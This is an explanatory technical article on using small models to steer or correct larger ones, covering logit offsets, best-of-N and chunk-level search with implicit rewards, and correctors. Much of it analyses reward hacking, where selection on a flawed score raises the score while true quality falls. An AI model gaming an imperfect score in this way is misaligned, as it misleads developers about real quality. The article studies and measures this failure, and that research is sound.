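# Failures when small models steer or correct larger models during text generation

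## How a small model steers or corrects a larger one, and what counts as failure

Large language models are expensive to retrain, and the companies that own them often keep their internals private. Since about 2023, researchers have worked on avoiding both problems by leaving the large model unchanged and using a much smaller one to alter its output. The small model can shift the large model's word choices during generation, pick among several drafts, or rewrite the finished answer. *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the steering methods as "guidance–generation", where one model produces the text and another guides it. The target model is the large model whose output changes, a guide is a small model that scores or steers the text during generation, and a corrector is a small model that rewrites finished text.

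These methods assume that the target model contributes broader knowledge, gained from training on more text, while the small model contributes a sense of what a good answer looks like, learned with little compute. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this division. In its experiments, enlarging the general training mostly improved factual accuracy, while enlarging the later, specialised training mostly improved helpfulness. The assumption fails when the task needs judgment that the small model lacks.

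### Tokens, logits and frozen models

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{s(v)}}{\sum_{u} e^{s(u)}}$$

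where $s(v)$ is the logit of token $v$. The software then draws a token from these probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Adding the same constant to every logit changes nothing. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7.

The logits depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them using a huge body of general text, and fine-tuning then uses narrower material, such as computer code or answers that people preferred. A frozen model is one whose weights are kept fixed, so any change in its behaviour has to come from outside the model.

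The simplest way to steer a model from outside is to add a fixed list of adjustments, one per token, to its logits at every step, whatever the text. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) studies this method and derives the ideal adjustment that the fixed list approximates. For each candidate token, the ideal adjustment is the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward over all the ways the target model might continue from there. It changes with the prompt and with every word already written. A fixed list can't follow those changes, but a guide might, because it reads the same text and produces new values at each step.

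### Adding a logit offset

The best-known method needs two versions of the same small model, one before fine-tuning and one after. Both read the text so far. The difference between their logits, token by token, shows how fine-tuning changed the small model's preferences at this point in the text, and the method adds this difference, the logit offset, to the target model's logits:

$$p(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[\,s_{\text{target}}(v) + s_{\text{tuned}}(v) - s_{\text{untuned}}(v)\,\big]$$

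Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) call this proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Mitchell and colleagues had arrived at the same rule a few months earlier and called it emulated fine-tuning. They wrote it with log-probabilities instead of logits, but the two differ only by a constant at each step, which the softmax removes.

An example with two tokens shows what the subtraction does. Suppose the target model gives token A a logit of 2 and token B a logit of 1, so that A has a probability of 73%. The untuned small model gives A 3 and B 0, and the tuned one gives A 2 and B 1. Both small models rank A first, but fine-tuning lowered A's logit by 1 and raised B's by 1. Applying the same shift to the target model gives logits of 1 for A and 2 for B, so B now has a probability of 73%. Only the change in the small model's logits affects the target model, which is why a weak guide can help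 a strong target. The steered model can therefore choose a token that neither the target model nor the tuned small model ranked first.

Many versions multiply the offset by a strength, α. At zero, the target model runs unsteered, and larger values exaggerate the effect of tuning. The best value depends on the quality being measured. When Liu and colleagues raised α on a test of misleading questions, answers became steadily more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

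The arithmetic requires all three models to score the same vocabulary, or someone to build a mapping between vocabularies. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) built a mapping by matching tokens with similar spelling, which let one guide with 1.5 billion parameters (1.5B) steer target models from three other families. Their guide had learned to reason at length, so the offset had to sustain, over thousands of tokens, a habit such as backtracking, whereas most earlier uses had shifted vocabulary or style.

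### Subtracting a weak model's scores

Contrastive decoding (Li et al., 2023) scores each token by taking the large model's log-probability and subtracting the small model's, scaled by a constant. It uses no tuned model. The subtraction favours tokens that the large model rates as more likely than the small model does over tokens that both favour equally, such as those in a stock phrase, which owe little to the large model's extra ability.

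This scoring can favor an unlikely token over a correct one. With a scaling constant of 1, a token that both models give a 90% probability scores zero, even if it is correct. A token given 2% by the large model and 0.1% by the small one scores about 3 and is chosen instead. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem in their own method, where the ratio between the probabilities from the large and small untuned models can become extreme for unlikely tokens. When they turned off the reweighting for such tokens, factual errors per answer fell slightly at one setting and rose at two others.

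That ratio appears in both methods because the offset formula contains a contrast. The formula can be regrouped as the tuned small model plus the difference between the large and small untuned models. On this reading, the tuned small model writes the text and the target model improves it, so it is natural to ask how well the small model would have done alone.

### Choosing among continuations

A guide can also score complete answers without changing the target model's probabilities. In best-of-N, the target model writes N answers and the one the guide scores highest is kept. The score may come from a model trained to score answers, or from a pair of small models, one fine-tuned and one not. With a pair, the score is the log-probability of the whole answer under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the untuned one, so an answer scores high if fine-tuning made the small model more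 likely to write it. This difference is usually called the implicit reward because, under standard assumptions about fine-tuning, it recovers the reward that the tuning optimized.

Best-of-N wastes computation by finishing answers that went wrong early. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore applies the same score to unfinished answers, using an algorithm called chunk-level beam search. The algorithm has three settings: the number of partial answers to keep (W), the number of continuations to try for each (K), and the length of each continuation in tokens (L).

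1. Start with W empty answers to the prompt.
2. For each one, sample K continuations of L tokens from the frozen target model. This gives W × K candidates.
3. Score each candidate, from its first token to its last, by its implicit reward under the tuned and untuned pair.
4. Keep the W candidates with the highest scores and drop the others.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all W answers are complete. An answer that finishes early gains no more tokens but still competes.
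6. Return the complete answer with the highest score.

With W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5, the values in the summarisation experiment, the guide compares sixteen candidates every five tokens and discards twelve. The method becomes best-of-N when W = 1, K = N and L is infinite, and ordinary beam search when L = 1 and it tries every token in the vocabulary.

The score doesn't include the target model's probabilities. They matter only in step 2, where they determine which continuations are available. This is the method's main protection against a bad guide, because the guide can choose only from text that the target model was fairly likely to write. More candidates and shorter chunks weaken this protection, and Zhou and colleagues warn that strong steering is not always ideal. Step 4 also can't be undone, so if the guide misjudges the opening of a good answer, the search drops it permanently.

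Later variants loosen parts of this design. *W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the beam with a tree search that can return to a branch it passed over. Each branch takes the score of its best descendant, so a single overrated continuation can raise the whole branch's score. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) has a small model score candidate tokens at only some positions, and reports that the best share of positions to score is often even lower when the guide is much smaller than the target model. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a small, already tuned model writes the start of the answer and the target model continues it, with no scoring.

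### Rewriting the finished answer

A corrector reads the question and the target model's finished answer, then writes a new answer. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained correctors of 2B, 7B and 13B parameters to do this and applied each one to answers from eleven target models without further training.

Each of the corrector's training examples consisted of a question, an original answer from one of several open models, and a revised answer. GPT-4, a 70B Llama-2 model and human annotators wrote the revisions following set principles, and kept the original wherever it already met them. Before this main training, the corrector was trained to copy the original answer unchanged, which is useful because many answers need no correction. Part of the small corrector's judgment therefore comes from much larger models, so its success is only partly a case of a weaker model improving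 a stronger one.

Ji and colleagues argue that improving an existing answer takes less capacity than answering from scratch. This is more plausible for tone and safety than for facts or mathematics, where the corrector has to judge whether a much larger model got the answer right. The corrector is also the least constrained of the small models discussed so far. It can write text that the target model would never have produced, so it can add a mistake to an answer that had none.

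### Why people use these methods

Steering or correcting a large model with a small one can take far less computing power than fine-tuning the large one. Fine-tuning the 32B target model of Zhang and colleagues would take an estimated eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, whereas the logit offset needs no training of the target model and runs on the same two 46-gigabyte processors as the target model alone. Generation is slower, however, because every token takes one pass through the large model and two through small ones. In their unoptimised set-up, speed fell from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. Training a corrector takes the same resources however large the target model is. Ji and colleagues calculate that fine-tuning a 70B model with direct preference optimisation, a standard method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, would need 11.25 times the training resources of their 7B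 corrector. Developers can also reuse a corrector or guide on the next large model.

The other reason is access. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) recommends steering during generation because it is flexible when weights are frozen or inaccessible, but the methods differ in how much access they need. A logit offset needs the target model's scores for the vocabulary at every step, which commercial services rarely provide. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, a closed model, the service returned only the five likeliest tokens and could not continue a half-written answer, so they could use only multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. Chunk-level search only needs a service that will continue a given text. Zhou and colleagues ran it on another GPT-3.5 version, using 100-token chunks because the service reprocessed the whole text at every call. A corrector needs only the finished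 answer.

### Four comparisons

Whether steering has failed depends on which of four baselines it is compared with. Comparison with the target model alone shows whether steering improved the output. Comparison with the small tuned model alone shows whether the large model added enough to justify running it. Comparison with a directly fine-tuned target model shows how much performance is lost by steering instead of fine-tuning. Comparison with plain sampling from the unguided target model, at equal compute, shows whether guidance helped more than extra attempts would have.

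A result can pass one of these and fail another, as in an experiment by Liu and colleagues. They used a 7B model tuned on code to steer two general Llama-2 models, with 13B and 70B parameters, on a test of writing short Python functions. The scores are the percent chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | 13B target | 70B target |
|---|---|---|
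| Target model alone | 33.7 | 62.0 |
| Small tuned model alone | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Target model with logit offset | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| Target model tuned directly | 78.6 | 89.2 |
| Gap closed | 71% | 32% |

Steering nearly doubled the 13B model's score, a success against the first baseline. But the small model scored higher by itself, so anyone who already had it would have done better without the large model. With the 70B model, the steered version beat the small model by less than two points and fell far short of direct tuning. These models date from 2023, but the pattern also appears in 2025 experiments by Zhang and colleagues. On one set of competition problems, the steered model scored 19.2, the target model alone 8.3, and the guide alone 18.8.

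The last row of the table uses the most common summary figure in this literature:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{directly tuned} - \text{base}}$$

where "base" is the target model alone. A value of 0% means that steering achieved nothing, and 100% means that it matched direct tuning. The figure leaves out the small model, which is how the 13B case can look better than the 70B case in the table while being the worse bargain. Mitchell and colleagues use a different scale, on which 0 is the small tuned model and 1 the large tuned model. On that scale the 13B result would be about −0.33 and the 70B result about 0.09, which reverses their order.

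The share of the gap closed also depends on which tuned model is used for comparison. Zhang and colleagues report that their offset closes 45% of the gap to a version of the target model tuned on 1,000 examples, but 30% of the gap to one tuned on 800,000. The same result is also a relative improvement of 21.5% over the target model. Averages can also hide large differences between tasks. For general instruction-following, Liu and colleagues report an average gap closed of 88% at 70B, but their scores work out at about 53% for arithmetic word problems and over 120% for open-ended questions that invite false answers, where direct tuning did worse than steering.

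Studies omit or alter the equal-compute comparison more often than any other. In its plain form, the target model uses the whole budget to generate more answers on its own. The evaluator then takes the most common final answer or measures coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples. Zhou and colleagues match the budget by setting N equal to W × K, but their best-of-N baseline uses the same pair of small models to pick the winner. This measures what chunk-level search adds to choosing among whole answers, but not how much the guide's scores contribute. That addition can be small. With one pair of guides, GPT-3.5's length-corrected win rate against a stronger model rose from 16.0% to 19.6% with best-of-4 and to 20.1% with the search, so choosing among whole answers accounted for nearly all of the gain.

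Counting samples can also give a misleading comparison of compute. Zhang and colleagues found that four steered attempts solved more of a set of competition problems than sixteen attempts by the target model alone. But the steered attempts are longer and each token takes more time, so the saving in compute is less than fourfold.

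## Why searching against an imperfect score can backfire: the theory

Best-of-N and chunk-level search can both use the implicit reward to measure quality. A standard mathematical description of fine-tuning justifies this, but the justification is weaker when a pair of small models scores text that a larger model is writing. Separate theorems show how strong selection on a flawed score can lower quality.

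### How fine-tuning defines a reward

Suppose a reward function r(x, y) gives every answer y to a prompt x a number for its quality. Fine-tuning starts from an untuned model, π_ref, which writes the answer with probability π_ref(y|x). It looks for a new model, π, that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the old one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it has moved:

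$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. It becomes large when the new model often writes answers that the old one would almost never have written. Tuning maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the price of moving away. The solution, which is called π*, has a simple form:

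$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by its exponentiated reward, and the normaliser Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To see why no other model does better, substitute this expression into the objective. For any model π, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

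$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Suppose an untuned model writes each of two answers half the time, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 1. Tuning moves the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The log ratios are then 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do. The missing constant, log Z(x), is 0.62 for both answers, so a search that compares answers to one prompt can ignore it. The constant varies between prompts, so a higher log ratio on one question than on another doesn't mean the answer is better.

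Mitchell and colleagues point out that this applies to any fine-tuned model, however it was trained, because there is always some reward for which that model is the exact optimum. But this is the reward the small model learned, which may differ from the one its developers intended. For example, if tuning taught the model to prefer long answers, the implicit reward favours length.

### Reading a partial score as a forecast

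A model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the log ratio splits into a sum:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything before it. This reward is given at every token, whereas an ordinary reward is given only when the answer is complete. That doesn't by itself make the running total useful, because in most search problems a partial total is a poor guide to the final result.

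Zhou and colleagues argue that this running total is an exception. Their argument uses the value of an unfinished answer, V*, which is the final reward to expect if the tuned model π* writes the rest, minus the KL penalty still to come. For an optimally tuned model, each token's score equals the change in value that the token causes:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})} = V^*(x,y_{\le t}) - V^*(x,y_{<t})$$

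At the last token, the actual reward replaces the new value. When the scores are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the current value minus the value of the prompt alone. Every candidate has the same prompt, so ranking unfinished answers by their total scores so far is the same as ranking them by how well they are expected to turn out.

### When a different model writes the rest

The forecast assumes that the small tuned model will finish the answer, but during steering, the target model finishes it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the value is "not necessarily achievable by the searched policy" and treat it as an approximation. The approximation can fail even if the guide ranks finished answers perfectly.

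In an invented example, an answer can open with a careful derivation (A) or a shortcut (B). A correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 1. The forecasts in the table use an equivalent formula for the value, the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward over a model's untuned continuations.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Small untuned model finishes correctly | 5% | 20% |
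| Small tuned model finishes correctly | 13% | 40% |
| Target model finishes correctly | 60% | 30% |
| Forecast from the small pair | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Forecast based on the target model | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The guide scores the shortcut higher than the derivation because the small model would probably get the derivation wrong, but the target model is twice as likely to succeed with the derivation as with the shortcut. A search that keeps only one opening would therefore drop the derivation. Best-of-N avoids this error because it scores only finished answers.

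The best search settings in Zhou and colleagues' experiments are consistent with forecasts being better on some tasks than others. For making film reviews positive, short chunks worked best, as did keeping one partial answer and trying sixteen continuations of it. For summaries, medium chunks worked best, and keeping eight partial answers with two continuations each beat keeping one. A summary's quality depends more on what comes later, so it makes sense to postpone decisions.

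The logit offset has the same weakness. Ideally, it would multiply the target model's probability for each whole answer by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned one's, then divide by the total over all answers. Nobody can compute that total, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 answers of 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues therefore use the softmax in the offset formula to normalise at each token instead.

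This shortcut would be exact if the target model were the untuned small model, because the normaliser would equal 1 at every token. With a larger target model, the normalisers differ between openings and indicate how well the target model could continue from each one. Dividing by them at every step discards that information. In the example above, suppose the target model and the untuned small model both choose opening A half the time. The ideal rule would raise A to 57%, but the offset lowers it to 45%.

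### How selection magnifies a rare flaw

So far the reward has been correct. Now suppose 1% of the target model's answers are bad, but the guide scores them above everything else. Best-of-N picks a bad answer whenever the N samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. To show the benefit of selection as well, suppose another 10% of answers are excellent and the guide correctly ranks them above the ordinary 89%.

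| Samples (N) | Picks a bad answer | Picks an excellent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 4 | 4% | 33% |
| 16 | 15% | 70% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

The chance of an excellent answer peaks at about 73%, when N is 23, and then falls. The guide is no less accurate at N = 256 than at N = 4, and it would misrank only about 2% of random pairs of answers. The average score it gives the chosen answer keeps rising as N grows. This is overoptimisation, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Experiments with a known true reward have produced curves of the same shape.

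The decline depends on the guide ranking bad answers above good ones. If the guide can only accept or reject answers, and it accepts some bad ones, success levels off with more sampling at a precision ceiling, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

### What the theorems on best-of-N establish

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives general bounds for this trade-off. They describe how far the average true reward of best-of-N falls below that of a better model that a developer might hope to match. The bounds depend on two quantities. The first, ε², is the guide's mean squared error on answers that the target model writes. The second, C, measures how rare the better model's answers are under the target model. In the example, a model that wrote only the excellent answers would have C = 10, because they make up a tenth of the target model's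 output. The paper calls C "coverage", but it is different from the share of problems with at least one correct sample.

With rewards between 0 and R, and N large enough relative to C, they prove that

$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The symbol ≲ omits a constant factor, so the bound shows how the shortfall changes with N but doesn't give a specific number of samples to use. As N grows, the fraction shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but the square root grows because the batch is also more likely to include rare answers on which the guide may be badly wrong. At the best N, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

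Huang and colleagues also prove that the shortfall can be as large as this analysis suggests. For any reasonably large N, they construct a case where it is about √(Nε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. They construct others where best-of-N can't get the shortfall below ε^(2/3). These worst cases show that decline can happen, but not that a particular guide will cause it.

Huang and colleagues show that every selection method has cases where the guide's errors cause a shortfall of at least ¼√(Cε²), even with unlimited samples. The same error causes a larger shortfall when good answers are rarer. This minimum is proportional to ε, so when ε is small, it is much lower than the ε^(2/3) for best-of-N. Ignoring the other factors, an error of 0.001 would allow a shortfall of 0.001 under an ideal method and 0.01 under best-of-N.

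Best-of-N can match the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor, if no answer is vastly more likely under the better model than under the target model. This condition usually fails for long, open-ended text. It is more plausible when answers are simply right or wrong, as in mathematics problems. In that setting, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already optimal, so there is less reason to use a more complicated selection rule.

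### When quality starts to fall

A developer can't tell from the bounds whether a particular guide will cause a decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this more directly. Khalaf and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when, beyond some threshold, stronger selection lowers the true reward even though the guide's score and the KL divergence from the original model keep rising. They replace each score with its percentile among the target model's answers, so the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and assume the true reward is bounded.

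Under these assumptions, they claim that as N grows, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It rises and then falls if true quality increases with the guide's score at the bottom of the scale and decreases at the top. The decline is therefore inevitable only for guides with this flaw, although their theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". A guide's accuracy on average answers matters less than whether its very highest scores go to worse answers than its merely high ones.

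The claim of a single turn is too strong as stated. It also needs true quality to change direction at most once as the guide's score rises. Suppose the true quality of an answer at percentile u is 0.5 + u − 2u^10 + 2u^100, which is always positive and bounded. Its average under best-of-N is

$$0.5 + \frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{2N}{N+10} + \frac{2N}{N+100}$$

Quality is 0.84 at N = 1, rises to 0.87 at N = 2, falls to 0.43 at N = 30 and rises again to 1.34 at N = 1,000. Such irregular errors in a guide may be unusual, but the stated assumptions allow them.

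### Does the objective matter?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, dispute the conclusion that best-of-N is a poor method. Developers of chat models rarely observe a true numerical reward and usually have comparisons, such as which of two answers a person preferred. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats a random answer from the target model, with ties counting as half. They measure the guide's error by how often it ranks two random answers incorrectly. This suits best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes the squared error but not the answer selected.

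Writing δ for this pairwise error, they prove that the shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

$$N\,\delta\,\log(1/\delta) + E_M, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\delta)}$$

where E_M is the part of the better model's probability that exceeds M times the target model's. It shrinks as N grows, because best-of-N can then reach rarer answers. A matching lower bound shows that no method based on sampling and scoring can do much better in the worst case, so best-of-N with the right N is optimal up to a logarithm.

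The two papers don't contradict each other. The cases that make best-of-N look bad in Huang and colleagues' analysis involve rare answers that strongly affect the average reward. Such answers barely affect a win rate, which counts the worst possible answer as one loss, the same as a slightly disappointing one. Win rate is a reasonable measure for everyday chat, but a poor one if a rare bad answer could do serious harm.

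Even when performance is measured by win rate, too much sampling backfires because the first term grows with N. In the 1% example, the win rate rises from 50% with one sample to 73% with 16, then falls to 8% with 256.

The guarantee also weakens when the opponent is another model, because Sriraman and Block's bound then multiplies the guide's error by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for an answer to the target model's probability for the same answer. L could be enormous in Zhou and colleagues' chat comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, since long answers from one model can be extremely unlikely under another.

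### What the remedies cost

A developer can stop at the right N. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates this N from a set of answers that have both the guide's scores and true scores. It finds the point where further selection would stop improving the true reward. The calibration is done only once, but someone has to supply the true scores, perhaps from a larger model that takes too much compute to run on every answer. The calibration then includes that model's mistakes. It also produces a single setting for all prompts, although quality may start to fall at different points for different prompts. And because HedgeTune looks for a point where the true-reward curve is flat, it could settle on the wrong peak if quality changes direction more than once.

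HedgeTune can also set the strength of softer selection rules. Soft best-of-N chooses randomly among the N answers, favoring those with higher scores, and a second parameter controls how much the scores affect the choice. Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, applies ordinary best-of-N but draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution and adds one. When scores are evenly spread, the result is within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the ideal trade-off between the guide's score and distance from the target model, so the method approximates fine-tuning on the guide's score with little computation. It doesn't protect against a bad score, so the average number of samples still needs calibration.

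Another approach is to limit how much a high score can raise an answer's chance of being chosen. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, uses one batch of samples to set a cut-off score. It then draws a second batch and accepts answers at random, with a probability that is zero below the cut-off and rises linearly above it. Quality can still fall as more samples are drawn, but not below a guaranteed level.

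With the right setting, this method reaches the theoretical floor for average reward, apart from a constant factor. But that setting depends on ε and C, which developers rarely know. The method also needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε^(2/3) for best-of-N with the best choice of N. Ignoring other factors, an error of 0.001 would mean 1,000 samples instead of 100. Huang and colleagues show that any method reaching the floor needs roughly this many samples. Sriraman and Block add that this method can do arbitrarily worse than their own remedy when measured by win rate.

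Their remedy is simpler: draw N answers and return a random one from the top N/M. In the 1% example, an M of 10 means choosing from the top tenth. With a large N, that tenth consists of the bad 1% of answers and nine-tenths of the excellent 10%. The method returns an excellent answer about 90% of the time, better than best-of-N at any N, and increasing N further does no harm. But M still needs tuning. If M is 100, the top hundredth consists of bad answers, so the method returns one almost every time. If M is 2, it returns an excellent answer only about a fifth of the time. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where developers don't need quality to hold up as N grows.

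These guarantees are harder to apply when a small guide steers a large model, because both Huang and colleagues and Sriraman and Block measure the guide's error on the large model's own answers. A pair of small models used as the guide may have been trained on quite different text, so its error on those answers could be much larger than its test results suggest.

The theorems are also limited to selection among whole answers, whereas chunk-level search selects repeatedly. Best-of-16 can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely as it was under the target model. A search that keeps the best of 16 chunks has the same limit at each step, but the limits multiply, so after 20 steps it could in principle make an answer 16^20 (about 10^24) times as likely. Sampling a small number of candidates per step therefore gives much weaker protection than sampling the same number of whole answers.

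## Experiments with a known true reward: measuring overoptimisation

The theorems allow true quality to fall while a guide's score rises, but the score alone can't show when this has happened. People could judge the selected answers instead, but one sweep may involve thousands of answers to each prompt. Most researchers therefore use a synthetic experiment. They choose a scoring function, the gold reward, to stand in for human judgment, and they train the guide only on labels from that function. The design has five steps:

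1. Choose a gold reward, usually a model trained on human judgments.
2. Collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and use the gold reward to label one of each pair as better.
3. Train a smaller model on these labels. This is the guide.
4. Select or steer the target model's text with the guide's score.
5. Grade the resulting text with the gold reward, then repeat with stronger selection.

Step 2 often includes some chance. Zhou and colleagues drew each label at random, with a probability that depends on the difference in gold reward:

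$$P(y_1 \text{ labelled better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

An answer that is 2 points better wins 88% of the time. This imitates the inconsistency of human judges and means the guide learns from some wrong labels.

### The first curves

The best-known early use of the design is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Their gold reward was a 6B model, and their guides ranged from 3M to 3B parameters. They measured the strength of selection by the KL divergence from the unguided model, which for best-of-N depends only on N:

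$$D = \log N - 1 + \frac{1}{N}$$

The gain in gold reward from best-of-N then followed a simple curve:

$$\text{gain} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D}$$

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the guide's errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Suppose the peak comes at N = 16, where D is 1.84. Under the formula, the gain then falls to zero at D = 7.34, or about 4,200 samples. Best-of-N therefore tolerates overshooting fairly well, because a developer has to exceed the best N by a factor of about 260 before selection does worse than no selection.

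Larger guides gave higher peak quality and smaller declines afterwards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also enlarged the model that wrote the answers, from 1.2B to 6B parameters. The larger model gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at about the same distance. This is mildly encouraging for weak guides, since the guide's errors did no more damage when the model it guided was larger.

Their guides were separate reward models, whereas many steering methods use the implicit reward defined by a tuned model and its untuned version. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied the training that produces such pairs in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained summarisation models of 1B to 6.9B parameters with direct preference optimisation and two related methods, none of which trains a separate reward model. As the tuned models moved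 further from their starting points, quality rose and then fell, often before the end of the first pass through the training data. The decline was worse in the smaller models.

That study used GPT-4 as the judge, so it isn't strictly a gold-reward experiment. It also measured the tuned models' own outputs, not their effect when steering another model. But it suggests that a small tuned model can be overoptimised before it is used to steer a larger one, in which case its implicit reward already contains the errors when steering begins.

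### GPT-2 guides for models of up to 8B

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested implicit rewards directly on continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarising Reddit posts. The gold reward for the reviews was the log-odds of "positive" under a small sentiment classifier. For the summaries, it was the score from a 7B reward model they had trained on human comparisons.

The guide was a pair of GPT-2 models with 124M parameters each, a design already five years old. The researchers made the untuned model by training GPT-2 on every answer in the labelled pairs, good and bad, which mainly taught it the format. They then used direct preference optimisation on the labels to produce the tuned model. Because both models had learned the format of a summary, the difference between them mostly reflects which summaries the gold reward scores higher.

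This pair steered two larger GPT-2 models (774M and 1.5B), Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 1,000 test prompts. The search used W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5 throughout. For summaries, it beat both best-of-16 and the logit offset by a wide margin and nearly matched direct fine-tuning of the target models. All the targets except the 774M model already summarised better than the tuned GPT-2, so the guide improved models that were better than it at the task.

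On film reviews, the logit offset beat the search wherever the vocabularies matched. Zhou and colleagues think this is because changing single words, such as "hate" to "love", is enough for that task. The comparison somewhat favours the offset, because they reported its best result from five strengths but did not tune the search.

Whether these experiments reach the point of overoptimisation depends on the task, and on film reviews they apparently don't. The best offset strength was 4, the largest of the five tested. The search also did best with its greediest settings, a single partial answer and short chunks. These settings are all at or near the strong end of what the researchers tried, so the true reward may peak beyond the range they tested.

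On summaries, medium-length chunks worked best. Shortening them gave the guide more control but lowered the gold reward. This is the closest the study comes to a measured decline, but the gold reward alone doesn't show the cause. The search may have found text that the guide scored too highly, which would be overoptimisation. Or the guide may have scored unfinished summaries inaccurately and dropped good ones early, in which case its score for the final text could have fallen too.

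Zhou and colleagues warn that stronger steering can cause overoptimisation, but they do not report gold reward falling as the number of candidates grows. Selection in these searches accumulates with each chunk. A 50-token text takes ten choices among 16 chunks, which can bring the KL divergence to 18.4. Best-of-N would need about 250 million samples to reach the same divergence. If gold reward did not fall under that much selection, the GPT-2 pair was a very good guide for film reviews, which is plausible because positive sentiment is easy to learn.

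In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also used the pair's implicit reward to fine-tune two larger models on the review task. These models scored higher on the gold reward than the tuned GPT-2, which averaged about 4.6.

### Sweeps with thousands of samples

Two papers from 2025 followed the curves much further, using best-of-N and ordinary reward models as guides. Khalaf and colleagues begin with an example that can be worked out exactly, in which the guide's score x is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x). The best answers are therefore at about the 92nd percentile of the guide's ranking, and the top answer earns nothing. Average true reward, scaled so that the best possible answer earns 1, is 0.19 with one sample, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 samples, and falls to 0.32 with 80.

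Their next experiment used a realistic set of scores with a deliberate flaw. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, scored them with a reward model, and treated those scores as the truth. The guide used the same scores but reversed the ranking of the top group, which was the best 5% of summaries in the mildest version. Quality rose and then fell as N increased, and from about 50 samples onwards, a well-tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more reward than ordinary best-of-N.

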